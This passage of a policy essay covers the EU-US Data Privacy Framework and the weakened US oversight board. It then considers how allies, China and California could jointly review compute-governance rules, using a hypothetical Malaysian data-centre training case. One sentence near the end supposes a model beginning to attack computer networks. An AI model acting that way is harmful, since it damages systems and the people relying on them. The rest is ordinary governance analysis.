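EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023. Europeans who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain through their own authorities. An official in the office of the US director of national intelligence investigates, and a body called the Data Protection Review Court can review the decision.

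A European complainant cannot see the secret file. The executive order that created this system therefore encouraged the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to check each year how officials were handling complaints, as PCLOB explained in November 2025. The board was also supposed to examine whether the agencies had adopted the order's new privacy safeguards. The European Commission could not send its own staff into the National Security Agency, so findings from Americans with clearance mattered a good deal to it. But the order only "encouraged" the annual check, so the board, being independent, could have declined to do it.

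When the administration ordered the board's Democratic members to resign in January 2025, The Record warned that this could jeopardise the framework. In a brief supporting the dismissed members, law professor Peter Swire argued that the board's independence had helped American negotiators sustain trade with Europe worth trillions of dollars (Swire (2025), *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees*).

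The framework has survived so far. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe, whose appeal is pending. In April 2026, the board was reviewing how European complaints were handled, according to Newman (2026), in *Handling of EU data-transfer complaints under review by US oversight board*. Its remaining member, Beth Williams, spoke that month at a privacy conference in Venice (Williams (2026), in *International Cooperation for Data Governance*). In July, she met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's "continuing role", according to PCLOB.

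The Commission can therefore still point to an American reviewer, but the board has only one member left, so nobody on it can dissent. The staff issued their 2026 report on foreign surveillance under a "Sub-Quorum Policy", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A finding that officials handle European complaints properly might be correct, but Europeans would have less reason to believe it than in 2024.

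The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened another part of the framework. The Commission's decision approving the framework refers to the independent Federal Trade Commission 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group that wants the EU to withdraw the decision. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a review in July. But *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both sides told a conference in November that they remained confident. A Commission official said the ruling chiefly concerned commercial use of data rather than government access to it. This offers little reassurance about the board, because the board deals with government access.

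More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, so withdrawing it would hurt many companies that had nothing to do with the dismissals. This gives the Commission a strong reason to keep finding the American safeguards good enough. A government that relied on a foreign compute reviewer would face the same temptation, and should agree in advance on steps short of withdrawal. For example, if the reviewer's post stayed empty for 90 days, that government could start asking companies for original records instead of accepting the reviewer's summary.

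### What allies could do about compute

Reviewers could most easily start with common definitions and statistics, because these don't require anyone to share secrets. The 4,000 chips in Malaysia would count as 63 million TPP in American records and as 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a European count. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, they would appear in Malaysian electricity figures as 5.6 megawatts. A reader could easily mistake these figures for three different clusters. Reviewers could agree to publish chip counts, chip types and hours of use together, and to use the same test to identify a customer's ultimate parent.

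The international network of AI institutes could help with the definitions. Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain and Singapore, launched it in November 2024 to cooperate on the science of testing AI. It could propose a common rule on whether to count the compute used in abandoned training runs or in generating text to train another model. It shouldn't become the reviewer, because its members are mostly evaluators or parts of governments, and the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. Malaysia is also not a member. Even perfect statistics would show only how much compute customers used, not whether one of them had given the Commission a false figure.

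Parallel reviews could get closer to an answer. The American and European reviewers could spend the same three months on one issue, such as whether regulators check developers' figures against usage logs. They would use the same list of questions and publish on the same day. In the Malaysian case, the American reviewer might report that BIS had never asked what its licensed customers trained, and the European reviewer might report that the Commission had accepted figures without seeing a log. Legislators could see the gap in oversight from the two reports without learning the customer's name.

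Compute reviewers can also see records with a company's consent, an option that intelligence overseers mostly lack. Unlike the British report, which belongs to Britain, the usage logs belong to companies that can agree to share them. As a condition of a licence, BIS could require the customer to let the cloud provider show its logs to named foreign reviewers. The EU could require the same consent from developers who train abroad and sell in Europe. The European reviewer could then compare 1.2 × 10^25 with 8 × 10^24 and ask for the list of training jobs.

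Consent obtained this way is not entirely voluntary, and some customers would move to a provider that BIS does not control. Malaysia might also object to foreign officials collecting records from its territory. It should therefore be a party to the arrangement and receive the findings about its own data centres. Malaysia would have more reason to agree if the reviewers also examined whether the diversion warning was still justified.

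Exchanging cleared staff would suit the Five Eyes countries best, since their governments already share secrets routinely. A British engineer could spend six months with the American reviewer and learn how BIS interprets a hardware log. But the engineer could not take the files home, and might return to London knowing that a British report was wrong but not allowed to explain why. Exchanges would improve reviewers' methods more than they would close gaps in their information, unless the governments also relaxed originator control for reviewers. The EU would need further agreements on clearance before it could take part fully.

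A joint reviewer would have the best chance of settling the Malaysian case. The United States, the EU and Malaysia could agree to appoint a small panel with the right to read the licence file, the Commission's file and the logs. A partial precedent is the 2010 agreement that gives the US Treasury access to European payment data for tracking terrorist finance. Under it, the European Commission appoints an overseer who works in Washington, sees the Treasury's searches and can block those that break the agreement. The overseer has more power than a reviewer would, but the arrangement shows that the United States can admit a foreign appointee to a sensitive programme when it wants something in return.

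A joint reviewer would take more time and probably be less candid. Governments might need years to negotiate access, and each would want to check the report before publication. If all three could delete passages, the published report might be shorter than one any of them would have produced alone. The panel should therefore begin with one narrow question, such as whether developers' figures match the logs, and leave the merits of each country's policy to that country's own reviewer. Allies could start work on definitions and parallel reviews next year, then use what they learn to decide whether a joint panel is worthwhile.

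### What China could join

The BIS rule exists to keep Chinese companies from using American chips, so China has little reason to help a reviewer improve it. The United States would not want a Chinese official to learn which customers it suspects or how data centres trace those customers' owners. That rules out exchanges of cleared staff and a joint reviewer for this rule. A Chinese parent company might let a reviewer see its subsidiary's training records in return for a licence, but Beijing could stop it.

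Common definitions are more realistic. Both countries might benefit from counting operations in the same way, especially if they wanted to compare their largest training runs. Parallel reviews could work for a rule that both countries had imposed on their own developers, such as a duty to report serious incidents. Each country would review its own system and publish what it chose. Nobody outside China could easily check the Chinese report, so its claims would still need independent evidence.

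After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Officials might use the channel to send an urgent warning if the model in the Malaysian case began attacking computer networks. Neither the channel nor the dialogue gives a reviewer access to licence files or usage logs, but officials could use the dialogue to agree on definitions. If the two governments later agreed to limit training runs, they would need inspectors to verify compliance. A reviewer in each country could help by examining how its own government was applying the agreement, but would not replace the inspectors.

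### Federal and Californian reviewers

Similar gaps can occur within one country. Suppose a Californian developer rents the other half of the Malaysian data centre and trains a model there with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must report critical safety incidents to California, while BIS holds the licence file for the Chinese-owned customer in the same building. If an incident involved both customers, a Californian reviewer could read the state's report and a federal reviewer could read the BIS file, but neither would automatically have the right to read both.

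California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with some equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. This would spare developers from reporting twice, but it could also leave the Californian reviewer with no state file to examine at a time when the state relies on federal officials to read the reports.

These problems are much easier to solve than the international ones. All the classified American material belongs to one government, which already gives security clearances to some state officials. Congress could let the federal reviewer share company records with a state reviewer who had the same duty to protect them, and California could make access to federal reports a condition of accepting them. The two reviewers could also send a company one joint request for records. Sharing foreign intelligence would still require the consent of the country that supplied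 it, so a Californian reviewer might see the American material in a file but not a British report.
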